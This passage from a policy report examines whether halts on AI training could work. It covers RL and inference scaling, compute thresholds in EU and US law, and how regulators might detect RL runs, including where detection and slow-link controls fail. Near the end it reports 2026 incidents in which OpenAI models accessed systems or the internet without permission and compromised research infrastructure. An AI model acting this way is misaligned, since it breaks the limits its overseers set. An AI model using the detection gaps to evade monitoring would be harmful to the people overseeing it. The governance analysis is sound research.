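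Researchers could measure this directly by retraining one base model, such as DeepSeek-V3, every year with the best methods then available. They would have to exclude any teacher model that depended on newer pretraining, because no such teacher would exist under a halt. In some tests, they would also need to hold answer length constant to separate the effect of RL from that of extra inference. A pretraining halt could stay effective for a long time if the yearly gains shrank towards zero, but would do so for only a few years if the old model kept improving at a steady rate. At the scale of R1-Zero, each round would take about 100,000 chip-hours, which a government could easily afford, though a test at frontier scale would need far more.

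A second experiment would show how much the size of the base model matters. Researchers would pretrain a series of models on the same data with, say, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, then apply different amounts of RL to each, from 1 per cent to ten times its pretraining compute. If the smallest model with the most RL overtook the largest model with the least, a limit on pretraining would offer little protection on that kind of task. Khatri and colleagues list a scaling law covering pretraining compute, model size and RL data as the natural next step. The tests should include long tasks and work that no program can check, because most of what is known about the limits of RL comes from short problems in mathematics and programming.

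## How far inference compute and scaffolding can replace a larger pretrained model

Even if a halt covered RL as well as pretraining, anyone with a finished model could still run it with more compute per answer or build better software around it. How far this could replace a bigger training run depends on how much inference compute it takes to match a given increase in training compute, and on how much inference compute a model can use before the gains stop. Several researchers have estimated the first quantity and got similar answers, but they know much less about where the gains stop.

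### Ways to spend more on an answer

At two operations per active parameter per token, the compute for an answer is roughly:

Inference FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens generated

The simplest way to use more compute is to let the model reason for longer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls this sequential scaling, because each step builds on the ones before it. The model can split a problem into parts and catch its own mistakes. But an uncaught early error can spoil the rest of the answer, and very long texts take more compute than the formula implies, because the model relates each new token to all the earlier ones.

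Parallel scaling means generating many separate attempts and selecting one. When developers can't reliably check the answers, they often take the most frequent one. This fails if the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one, and extra attempts then make selecting the wrong answer more likely. A second model can score the attempts instead, but how well this works depends on how accurate the scores are.

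Search combines the two approaches by exploring several partial solutions, dropping the weak ones and extending the rest. Better training greatly reduces the computation needed. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined over 100 million positions a second. DeepMind's AlphaGo used trained networks to narrow its search, and it played Go, a more complex game, at a superhuman level while examining orders of magnitude fewer positions.

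A developer can also give copies of a model different jobs, such as writing a program and looking for faults in it. Many such teams of agents rely only on elaborate prompts, though Epoch AI's *AI software progress* predicted in August 2025 that developers would start training agents to work together. A halt that covered post-training would prevent this training but not the use of prompts.

With many of these methods, accuracy rises by about the same amount each time compute grows tenfold, until accuracy levels off. If going from 10 attempts to 100 adds eight percentage points, going from 100 to 1,000 adds about eight more.

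### The exchange rate in 2023

The usual estimate comes from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*. They concluded that for most language tasks a developer could cut training compute by a factor of 10 by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute.

The evidence came from several quite different systems, including programs of various sizes that played the board game Hex with various amounts of search. A weak player could make up for a tenfold cut in training with about 40 times as much search. A strong player needed only about 13 times as much search to make up for a 40-fold cut. Close to perfect play, more search could no longer make up for less training, because reaching that level took both a well-trained network and a lot of search.

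Villalobos and Atkinson also used published results from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that wrote programs. When AlphaCode could submit only ten of its attempts, 28 times as much inference compute replaced a tenfold increase in training compute. Beyond that, generating more attempts didn't help, because the filter that chose which ones to submit didn't always pick the best. When a checker could test every attempt, a million times as much inference compute replaced a thousandfold increase in training compute. They had little confidence in the last figure, because they had extended the curve over twice the range of the data and because the gains on an easier mathematics test had already stopped.

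Combining methods can save more training compute than using one alone, but usually less than the sum of their separate savings, since two methods may make up for the same weakness in the model. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to save two or three orders of magnitude of training compute, and did not expect new methods of a similar kind to save more than three or four.

The most widely cited estimates of how much inference compute can replace training compute leave out chain-of-thought reasoning, because not enough data could be found on how it scaled. o1 and every later reasoning model depend on this method, so the estimates don't cover the kind of inference that people now use most.

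### Newer data, from reasoning models

Ruiloba Portilla's August 2026 analysis for MIRI used scores and token counts from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and training compute estimates from Epoch AI. His four main tests were GPQA Diamond, the 2025 AIME, Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of expert questions), and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each test, he sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each band.

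Scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off, both overall and among the models released in each half-year. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most tests their scores levelled off at a higher token count. The rate of gain showed no consistent trend.

These plateaus are less conclusive than they look. Each band contains different models, so the curve doesn't follow any single model as it reasons for longer. The band with the longest answers might score poorly because its models are weak and verbose. On the easier tests, the best scores are also close to 100 per cent, so the curve has to flatten.

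To measure how much inference compute can make up for less training compute, Ruiloba Portilla grouped the results by training compute and compared how many tokens each group needed to score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens for the test, and models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. The post gives this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but 1.6 million is only about 14 times 111,300, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. On the long-document test, neighbouring groups differed by about one order of magnitude.

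Token counts are also an imperfect measure of compute because, as Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains, a smaller model uses less compute per token. Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that compute per token grows with the square root of training compute. A model with a tenth of the training compute would then use about a third as much compute per token, so 14 times as many tokens would take only about 4.5 times the compute. That would make inference a considerably better substitute than the post suggests.

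The groups also mix models from different years, which biases the comparison in the opposite direction. A recent model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP may be compared with an older one trained with 10²⁵, so some of the apparent benefit of extra tokens may come from better training methods.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, so Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of the two is not affected by a gap in release dates. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train. It uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, against 3.6 billion for the smaller one, so generating each token takes only about 1.4 times as much compute. The larger model scored higher on every test at every level of reasoning effort.

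The benefit of extra reasoning varied a lot between tests. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from each tenfold increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools while dealing with customers, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that difficulty explains the pattern, since the larger model generally gained more on the harder tests. If so, a developer can't easily use inference to make up for a smaller model on hard problems. This pattern conflicts with a statement elsewhere in the post that the substitution works best on harder tasks. The gains were calculated from only two settings per model, low and high effort, so they can't show where either model would level off.

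Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that his data are limited. Few results remain once he divides them by training compute, tokens and release date. Most come from science and mathematics, and the training compute of most closed models is a rough estimate. He also considered only single runs, without repeated attempts and selection, the method for which Villalobos and Atkinson found the largest savings. His plateaus therefore describe longer reasoning, not inference as a whole.

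### Whether 10²⁴ FLOP could match 10²⁷

Ord's example was a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that matches one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times as much inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla thinks his findings slightly undermine this example, but his exchange rate is consistent with it. If replacing each order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.4 orders of inference compute, replacing three takes 4.2 orders, or about 16,000 times as much. At the corrected rate of 1.2, it takes 3.6 orders, or about 4,000 times as much. Ord's figure falls between the two. His later paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, uses a slightly less favourable rate, with 1,000 times the inference compute matching 100 times the training compute. At that rate, the smaller model would need about 32,000 times as much inference compute.

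The real disagreement is about whether the gains last that long. Ruiloba Portilla measured the trade over one order of magnitude of training compute, and the example needs three in a row. The point at which gains stop makes a far bigger difference than the exact rate:

| Useful increase in inference compute | Worth in training compute, at a rate of 1.4 | Worth in training compute, at a rate of 1.2 |
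|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 27 times | 46 times |
| 1,000 times | 140 times | 320 times |
| 10,000 times | 720 times | 2,150 times |

The last two columns show the part of the compute-equivalent gain, g, that comes from inference. In every row, a safety buffer of ten on a government's pretraining limit would have been too small.

If the plateau estimates by Pistillo and Villalobos are right, most tasks would never reach the bottom row. The exceptions are tasks in which software can test each attempt with little compute. Villalobos and Atkinson thought few economically important tasks were like this, but their possible examples were chip design and hacking, which is one of the dangers that governments most want to prevent.

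Some of the gain in the table would no longer be available if a halt began now. In 2023 Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to sell models that used little inference, which left plenty of room to add more. Today's leading models already reason at length by default, so their published scores include some of the benefit. However, developers can plan for heavy inference when they choose how to pretrain a model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) accounts for both the compute used and the performance gained by drawing many attempts from a model, and finds that training a smaller model on more text can then be a better use of compute. A smaller model uses less compute per attempt.

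Using far more inference compute on a single important question costs little. Writing 10,000 tokens with gpt-oss-120b takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand times as much is 10¹⁸ FLOP, which costs about a dollar at MIRI's price of a million dollars per 10²⁴ FLOP. The actual cost might be tens of times higher, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, but many individuals could still pay it. This estimate doesn't cover whether the model could do anything useful with so many tokens.

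### One model, two harnesses

Better software can raise a model's score without using more compute. The clearest recent case is GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people, who can solve all the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports results from two harnesses on the same games. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. The table gives the score and total cost at four of the six reasoning effort levels.

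| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward any notes it writes, but it loses its private reasoning after each action. The Provider Adapter preserves that reasoning between actions and also uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

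OpenAI had already tested both features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that Sol had to work out each game afresh at every move, because it could see its past moves and short notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the game's record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it generated a sixth as many tokens.

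In the cases that Astra solved with both harnesses, it also used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. No exchange rate between training and inference compute can describe a gain like this, and a cap on inference compute would not have prevented it.

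Not every task would show similar gains. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so the Standard harness discards reasoning that Astra had learned to rely on. Much of the 37-point gap may come from the harm of removing the model's memory rather than the benefit of clever software. Memory is also unusually important in a game that lasts hundreds of moves, and would make no difference to a single exam question. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work.

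The extra features also didn't make the older model, Sol, as good as the newer one, Astra. Sol scored 38.3 per cent with OpenAI's settings, well below the 62.7 per cent Astra scored without them, although the two scores come from different sets of games. Astra's training clearly mattered, but outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from pretraining.

A claim in Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* would be more worrying for supporters of a halt. The company, which makes an open-source kit for building agents, says its harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from an official 30.16 per cent to 99.95 per cent. If that is right, software alone more than tripled an older model's score. But the company was testing its own product, and it may have used the public games, while the official score comes from games that ARC Prize doesn't publish.

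Models can now write some of their own scaffolding. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For one maze game, Astra built a route planner, added rules for combat, modelled the moving guards and wrote a tool to compare its predictions with what happened. These programs did not change Astra's weights, so people could keep collecting and improving them during a halt on training.

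### How much recent progress came from inference

Ord has tried to separate how much of reasoning models' improvement came from training and how much from longer reasoning. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumes was its starting point. On a chart of scores against the number of tokens, with tokens on a logarithmic scale, the newer model's scores lie close to a straight line and the older model falls slightly below it. Ord attributes that gap to RL, because it is an improvement with the same number of tokens, and the rest of the rise to longer reasoning.

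By this method, RL added 6 percentage points on the hardest MATH problems and longer reasoning added 28. They added 9 and 15 points respectively on GPQA Diamond, and 4 and 45 on a mock AIME. Longer reasoning therefore accounted for 63 to 92 per cent of the gain. Ord estimates that the newer model could make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which supplied the data, found a roughly even split. It compared the two models' compute-equivalent gains and credited training with everything the newer model achieved with extended thinking switched off, even though the newer model still wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one. Ord's method corrects for this, so his split is probably more accurate on these tests, but it rests on one pair of models and three tests, two of them in mathematics. Epoch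 AI also found that about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning.

Longer reasoning helps mainly after RL. Most of the gain needed both, so any division of credit between them is partly arbitrary. If a government had stopped reasoning training in 2024, it would have prevented most of the gain that Ord attributes to inference. His result therefore doesn't mean that inference alone would have sustained progress if all training had halted.

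*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, objects that models also use more tokens because they now attempt bigger tasks. A person takes about ten times as long over a task ten times as big, without being any less efficient. The post would count a gain as inference scaling only if the model's cost rises relative to what a person would charge for the same task. It argues that most of the progress in 2025 probably did not involve such a rise, with the gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad as a likely exception. This is a hypothesis, since the post's curves use invented data to illustrate the idea. One reader proposed checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete.

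Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that RL has made some tasks possible that no amount of inference could reach before, and that the cost to users is temporary. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the total cost. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

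Under a halt on all training, only part of that decline would continue. Engineers could still write more efficient software for running models, and chips would still get cheaper. But developers also cut costs by training small models to imitate newer and better ones, and by training models to reason more concisely. A halt on pretraining alone would permit both, though developers might eventually run out of better models to imitate.

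### A test that would settle the question

Researchers could also use the series of models that would test the limits of RL, pretrained with 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, to measure how much inference compute it takes to replace a given amount of pretraining compute, and where adding more stops helping. They would give all three models the same reasoning training, then run each with up to 100,000 times its normal inference compute, measured in FLOP rather than tokens. Each model should try long reasoning, repeated attempts, search and teams of agents, because a plateau with one method is weak evidence of a plateau with the others. The tasks should be hard enough that the largest model scores well below the maximum.

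If the model trained with 10²² FLOP eventually matched the ordinary performance of the one trained with 10²⁴, inference would have replaced two orders of magnitude of training compute. If it levelled off well below that, no amount of inference compute would close the gap with those methods. Researchers could then freeze the weights and repeat the test every year with the newest scaffolding to see whether the plateau rises. A government would need that measurement to decide how long a halt on training could last.

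The same models could resolve the argument over Ord's split. Researchers would test each model before and after reasoning training, with both short and long answers. Each model's four scores would show how much training adds alone, how much extra tokens add alone, and how much requires both.

Running such a test on a thousand questions at 10¹⁸ FLOP each would take 10²¹ FLOP, a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain the largest model in the family. The result might not hold for frontier models with a hundred or a thousand times as much training compute. Only the companies that own those models could check, and they haven't published a comparison of this kind.

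## Whether a regulator could recognise the later stages as a run to halt

RL and inference can add a lot of capability to an existing model, so a government might want its stop requirement to cover them. Officials would have to know that an RL run was happening and be able to stop it before it had produced most of its gains. Current laws count some RL compute, but they use the total to decide which developers must report and test.

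### What the EU counts

The EU's AI Act gives developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" extra duties to test the models, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It presumes that a model poses such a risk once its cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate the total. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

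The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, especially compute that directly updates its parameters. Fine-tuning and RL therefore both count, although the annex on counting doesn't name RL. A consultation paper from the AI Office (2025), the part of the Commission that supervises these models, quotes a recital that lists RL among the usual ways of training them.

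Rollouts should count too. A developer that trains on private synthetic data must include the compute used to generate it, even for samples it throws away. In the European Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples, trains on the best 10 and counts all 100. By the same logic, rollouts that don't change the weights still add to the total. The formula based on parameters and training tokens would miss them, but the Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware:

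Training FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

The main omission is the compute used to train other models that help to train the final one. Developers needn't count the compute that trained a reward model or a distillation teacher, so the Commission's rules treat similar methods differently. The K2 team merged the weights of five specialists and would have to count the training of all five, whereas DeepSeek combined its specialists by distillation and could leave their training out.

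The estimate also has to be accurate only to within 30 per cent. The extra RL behind Olmo 3.1 was about 12 per cent of the main pretraining stage, so it could go undetected within that margin. The margin is acceptable for a rule that decides who must report, but not for one that forbids post-training above a fixed amount.

Compute used to answer customers doesn't count towards the EU's threshold. *The Inference Gap* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which matched o1's reported performance but took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a third of the threshold. The Commission could still designate such a model as a systemic risk if it judged the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent to those of models above the threshold. *The Inference Gap* proposes requiring developers to declare the most reasoning a user can request in one call and to test their models at that setting. This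 would help in choosing tests, but an agent may make hundreds of calls on one task, so a figure for each call doesn't limit the total reasoning.

### When another company does the training

Under the European Commission's rules, everything a developer does to its own model after the large pretraining run starts, including training after release, counts as part of the same model. Successive RL runs therefore add up, which they don't clearly do in the MIRI draft.

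Different rules apply when another company modifies the model. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission will generally presume that a modification is significant if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The company then becomes the provider of a new model and takes on its own duties. If it can't find out the original figure, it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives this threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

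A third of DeepSeek-V3's training compute is about 10²⁴ FLOP. Another company could repeat the RL that produced R1-Zero with less compute than that, even on Epoch AI's higher estimate of what the RL took. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended a stricter test for the United States, which would count fine-tuning if it used more than 15 per cent of the original training compute. R1-Zero's RL would exceed that threshold on Epoch AI's estimate of one-fifth, but not on the estimate of 3.75 per cent based on DeepSeek's figures.

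### When the EU hears about a run, and what it can order

The EU's duty to notify can start before a training run is complete, although *Beyond Training* describes existing thresholds as imposing obligations at completion. The European Commission expects developers to estimate their total compute before pretraining begins, because they have to reserve chips in advance. If the estimate passes 10²⁵ FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, they must keep monitoring their compute and notify the Commission once they can foresee passing the threshold. A company that pretrains a model below the threshold and later plans a large RL run could therefore have to notify the Commission before the RL begins.

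A developer that submits a notification doesn't have to wait for permission. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, as it stood in July 2026, contains the Commission's strongest powers. The Commission may request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The article doesn't mention halting a training run.

The Commission might argue that suspending an RL run is a way to reduce a serious risk. But it can request such a measure only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, and the evaluation could take longer than the run. During talks with the AI Office, a developer could also offer to suspend training, and the Commission could make that commitment binding. This would be the closest thing to a stop order, but the developer would have to offer it.

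### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification by the developer. The act is therefore clearer about RL than the EU's annex, but less detailed about the work that supports training.

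| Compute used for | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and RL | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Training a distillation teacher or reward model | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Answering customers | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |

Under SB 53, large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. Officials could learn from these summaries about a dangerous model before its release. California's attorney general can seek fines for violations, but the law creates no power to halt a run.

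New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and it covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million. It would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's law. Even the stricter version focused on deployment and gave no official a specific power to stop training.

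SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, came closer to regulating post-training separately. As Pistillo and Villalobos explain, it would have covered models that a developer made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million. It would also have required developers to be able to shut down a covered model's training promptly. The compute threshold for fine-tuning was more than 250 times the lower estimate of the compute used for R1-Zero's RL, but about a third of Ord's estimate for Grok 4's post-training.

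### How quickly a run crosses a limit

Suppose a government did have the power to halt a run when it crossed a limit. The time available would depend on how many chips the developer used. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at half their rated speed, take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP. If the same efficiency held for larger clusters, the times would be:

| Total FLOP | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
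|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 7.3 days | 2.8 hours | 1.7 minutes |
| 10²³ | 73 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | 2 years | 12 days | 2.8 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 20 years | 117 days | 28 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 200 years | 3.2 years | 12 days |

A company with 100,000 of these chips would therefore pass the draft agreement's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in about 17 minutes.

RL takes longer because it uses chips less efficiently. The lower estimate for R1-Zero implies that each chip worked at about a third of the speed Scher and colleagues assume. At that rate, 100,000 chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in just under an hour.

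The steps of an RL run also must happen largely in order, because each round of rollouts comes from a recently updated model. If an average answer has 5,000 tokens and the model generates 100 tokens a second, each round takes at least 50 seconds. The 8,000 steps that Epoch AI reports for R1-Zero would then take at least 4.6 days, unless the developer overlapped the rounds. A company couldn't finish that run in an hour by adding chips, but it could use them to generate far more rollouts in each round, and the run would then cross 10²³ FLOP within its first few hours.

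If officials needed one day to notice the run, confirm what it was and order a halt, 100,000 chips at R1-Zero's efficiency would perform 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that day, or 27 times the limit. In the two weeks that the EU allows for notification, the chips would perform almost 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the EU's threshold.

A low limit on post-training can therefore work only as a ban on starting larger runs or as a requirement to get approval before starting them. The MIRI draft uses both. Halting a run after it crosses the limit could still prevent further training, but the developer would already have a checkpoint trained well past the limit.

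Smaller developers work more slowly. The 224 processors used for Olmo 3.1's extra RL would have needed about two weeks to reach 10²³ FLOP, even at the generous estimate of their speed. An official who knew about the run would have had time to stop it. But small clusters are the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 H100s are easy to locate and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

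A much higher limit, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, would leave time for a halt. At R1-Zero's efficiency, 100,000 chips would take about 37 days to reach it, so inspectors already in the data centre could follow the run and intervene. But a limit that high would permit all but the very largest RL runs.

Approving RL runs in advance is also difficult because a developer usually fixes the length of pretraining beforehand, but may continue an RL run for as long as the model keeps improving, as the Olmo team did. The regulator could approve a maximum amount of compute and require a new application for anything beyond it. The developer could comply easily, because its staff can see how much compute a run has used. They also know which run to stop, as OpenAI's staff did when the company halted RL training in 2026, but an outside official would first have to identify the run among everything else the company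 was doing.

### What RL looks like from outside

Pretraining is relatively easy to notice because thousands of chips work in sync. Each processes a share of the text, and then the chips combine their corrections to the weights before starting the next step. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists the resulting signs of frontier-scale training: the number of chips, their steady use near peak speed, and particular patterns of communication between them.

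*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) described training as an especially practical stage to monitor because it needs so much compute. It proposed that cloud companies first filter workloads by size and ignore the vast majority of them.

In RL, some chips generate rollouts while others update the weights. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter and learning from it takes six, so generation accounts for a quarter of the operations if the developer trains on every rollout, and 57 per cent if it trains on only one in four.

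Generation takes up a larger share of the chips' time than these figures suggest. If it runs at 5 per cent of the chips' rated speed and the weight updates run at 40 per cent, generation takes about 73 per cent of the chip time, even when the developer trains on every rollout. Most of the chip time therefore goes to the same kind of computing the chips do when they answer customers.

The chips in an RL run also need less contact with one another. In pretraining, every chip has to exchange information at every step. In RL, separate groups of chips can write rollouts independently, exchanging only the finished text, its scores and an occasional new copy of the weights. This weakens the MIRI draft's proposal to prevent large-scale training with slow network links, which Scher and colleagues based on the algorithms of 2025. Slow links would still obstruct pretraining, but in an RL run only the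 chips that update the weights need the fastest connections.

An RL programme is also less likely to be one big job, because a company may try many tasks and scoring methods before choosing which to scale up. A regulator might see dozens of runs of different sizes, some that contribute to a released model and others that the company abandons. The EU excludes failed experiments from a model's compute total, but nobody can tell which experiments have failed until they are over.

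### Research on telling training from inference

Inspectors could begin with a data centre's power use. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) compares typical daily power profiles for training and inference. Average power is 98.7 per cent of the peak for training and 92.3 per cent for inference, where demand varies more over the day. The difference is small, and the profiles are synthetic rather than measured at real data centres.

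How chip use varies over the day might reveal more about whether a company is running RL than about what kind of computing the chips are doing. People use chatbots less at night, but an RL run can generate rollouts around the clock. Steady use would suggest that the chips weren't mainly serving the public, though a company generating synthetic data or processing a large batch of documents could produce the same pattern.

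Faster measurements can detect the rhythm of training, in which chips alternate between calculating and communicating. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three ways of recognising it. All three usually mistook five non-training workloads, including one form of inference, for training, and each of the five was classified as training in at least 97 per cent of the power traces. Two of the three methods also recognised one less regular form of real training in only about half of the traces. The paper concludes that a detection shows that something with a training-like schedule is running, but not that anyone is training a model.

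That would justify an inspection, but it would be a poor basis for an order to halt, because officials might shut down an ordinary service and miss an RL run with a less regular rhythm.

Looking inside the chips should be more reliable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers several possible signs of training. Numerical precision is a weak sign because developers sometimes train large models with the low-precision arithmetic associated with inference. Changes to the weights in memory are more promising because training must update the weights repeatedly. The paper rates this method as moderately feasible and estimates that it would take less than three years to develop.

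Changing weights are probably the most useful sign of RL. A chip that serves customers can keep the same weights for weeks, while a chip that generates rollouts needs new ones as the run progresses. Checking the weights could therefore distinguish the two even when their calculations look alike. But inspectors would have to protect trade secrets while examining the weights, and trust the device that made the measurement.

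Inspectors could also ask the developer to declare each workload, then rerun part of it themselves to see whether the results match. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes this method. For pretraining, inspectors would need the code, the data and a checkpoint. An RL run also depends on random choices and sometimes on the responses of outside tools, so the developer would have to record those as well. Rerunning the work helps only with declared runs. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the European Commission, examines how hard it is to verify both declared and undeclared runs.

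Remote checks on the chips aren't ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of little progress in the following year. They think engineers could then retrofit existing chips in one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Until then, inspectors would probably have to work inside the data centres, as they do at US commercial nuclear plants, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each plant.

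If a company cooperates, a person with access to its computer systems could recognise an RL run without any of this technology, because the run has code for scoring answers, a process that updates the weights, and a series of checkpoints. Recognising a run is much harder when the company or its government wants to hide the work.

### The largest runs are becoming easier to see

Small RL runs are the hardest to recognise, but the leading companies' runs have grown. If Ord's estimate for Grok 4 is right, its post-training took about 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as a very large pretraining run. To do that much work, a company has to reserve many chips for weeks and prepare enough tasks to keep them busy.

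The EU's reason for expecting early notice of pretraining therefore applies to these runs too. Legislators assumed that developers could predict whether they would cross the threshold because training takes a lot of planning. A developer that reserves 100,000 chips for a month of RL can make the same prediction. The prediction will be less exact if the developer might extend the run, but the approval could set a maximum.

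A regulator with access to a frontier company could therefore require approval for its largest RL runs, much as it could for pretraining. It would struggle to recognise the smaller ones. A hundred runs the size of R1-Zero's would take about 10²⁵ FLOP in total, a tenth of the estimate for Grok 4, and could easily pass for ordinary experiments.

A regulator could look for the later stages by accounting for all of a company's computing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes meters that would record how much work each chip does. Inspectors could compare the total with the company's records of training, research and customer use, then investigate any large difference. But at a company with 100,000 chips, an RL run like R1-Zero's would use only about as much computing as all the chips do in an hour. The records would have to account for well over 99 per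 cent of a month's computing before a run that small stood out.

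## What the halts of 2026 at OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

In 2026, without any government ordering them to, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their RL and some of the inference that supports it. Most of the halts followed incidents in which their models accessed computer systems or the internet without permission.

### OpenAI's halts in July and August

OpenAI's first halt withdrew a single model and affected only inference. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) describes the model, which worked for long periods on open-ended problems, including mathematics. In a limited trial among employees, it behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI stopped the trial, added tests, and had restored limited access by 22 July.

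A much larger halt began on 20 July, when OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company shut down the container service it used for training (containers are isolated compartments for running software). It also paused inference by frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. RL on tasks that need tools uses this kind of inference to produce its rollouts, so pausing it holds up the RL too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then decided workload by workload what could resume.

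In the same post, dated 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The company gave no dates for the pause but described it in the past tense, so it had probably ended. OpenAI's largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work continued. OpenAI stressed in its policy newsletter that it had not paused all research or training.

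OpenAI had a separate reason to slow work on its unreleased Astra model. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Of all the halts, this came closest to following a rule, though OpenAI had written the rule itself and announced eleven days later that it would revise the framework. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

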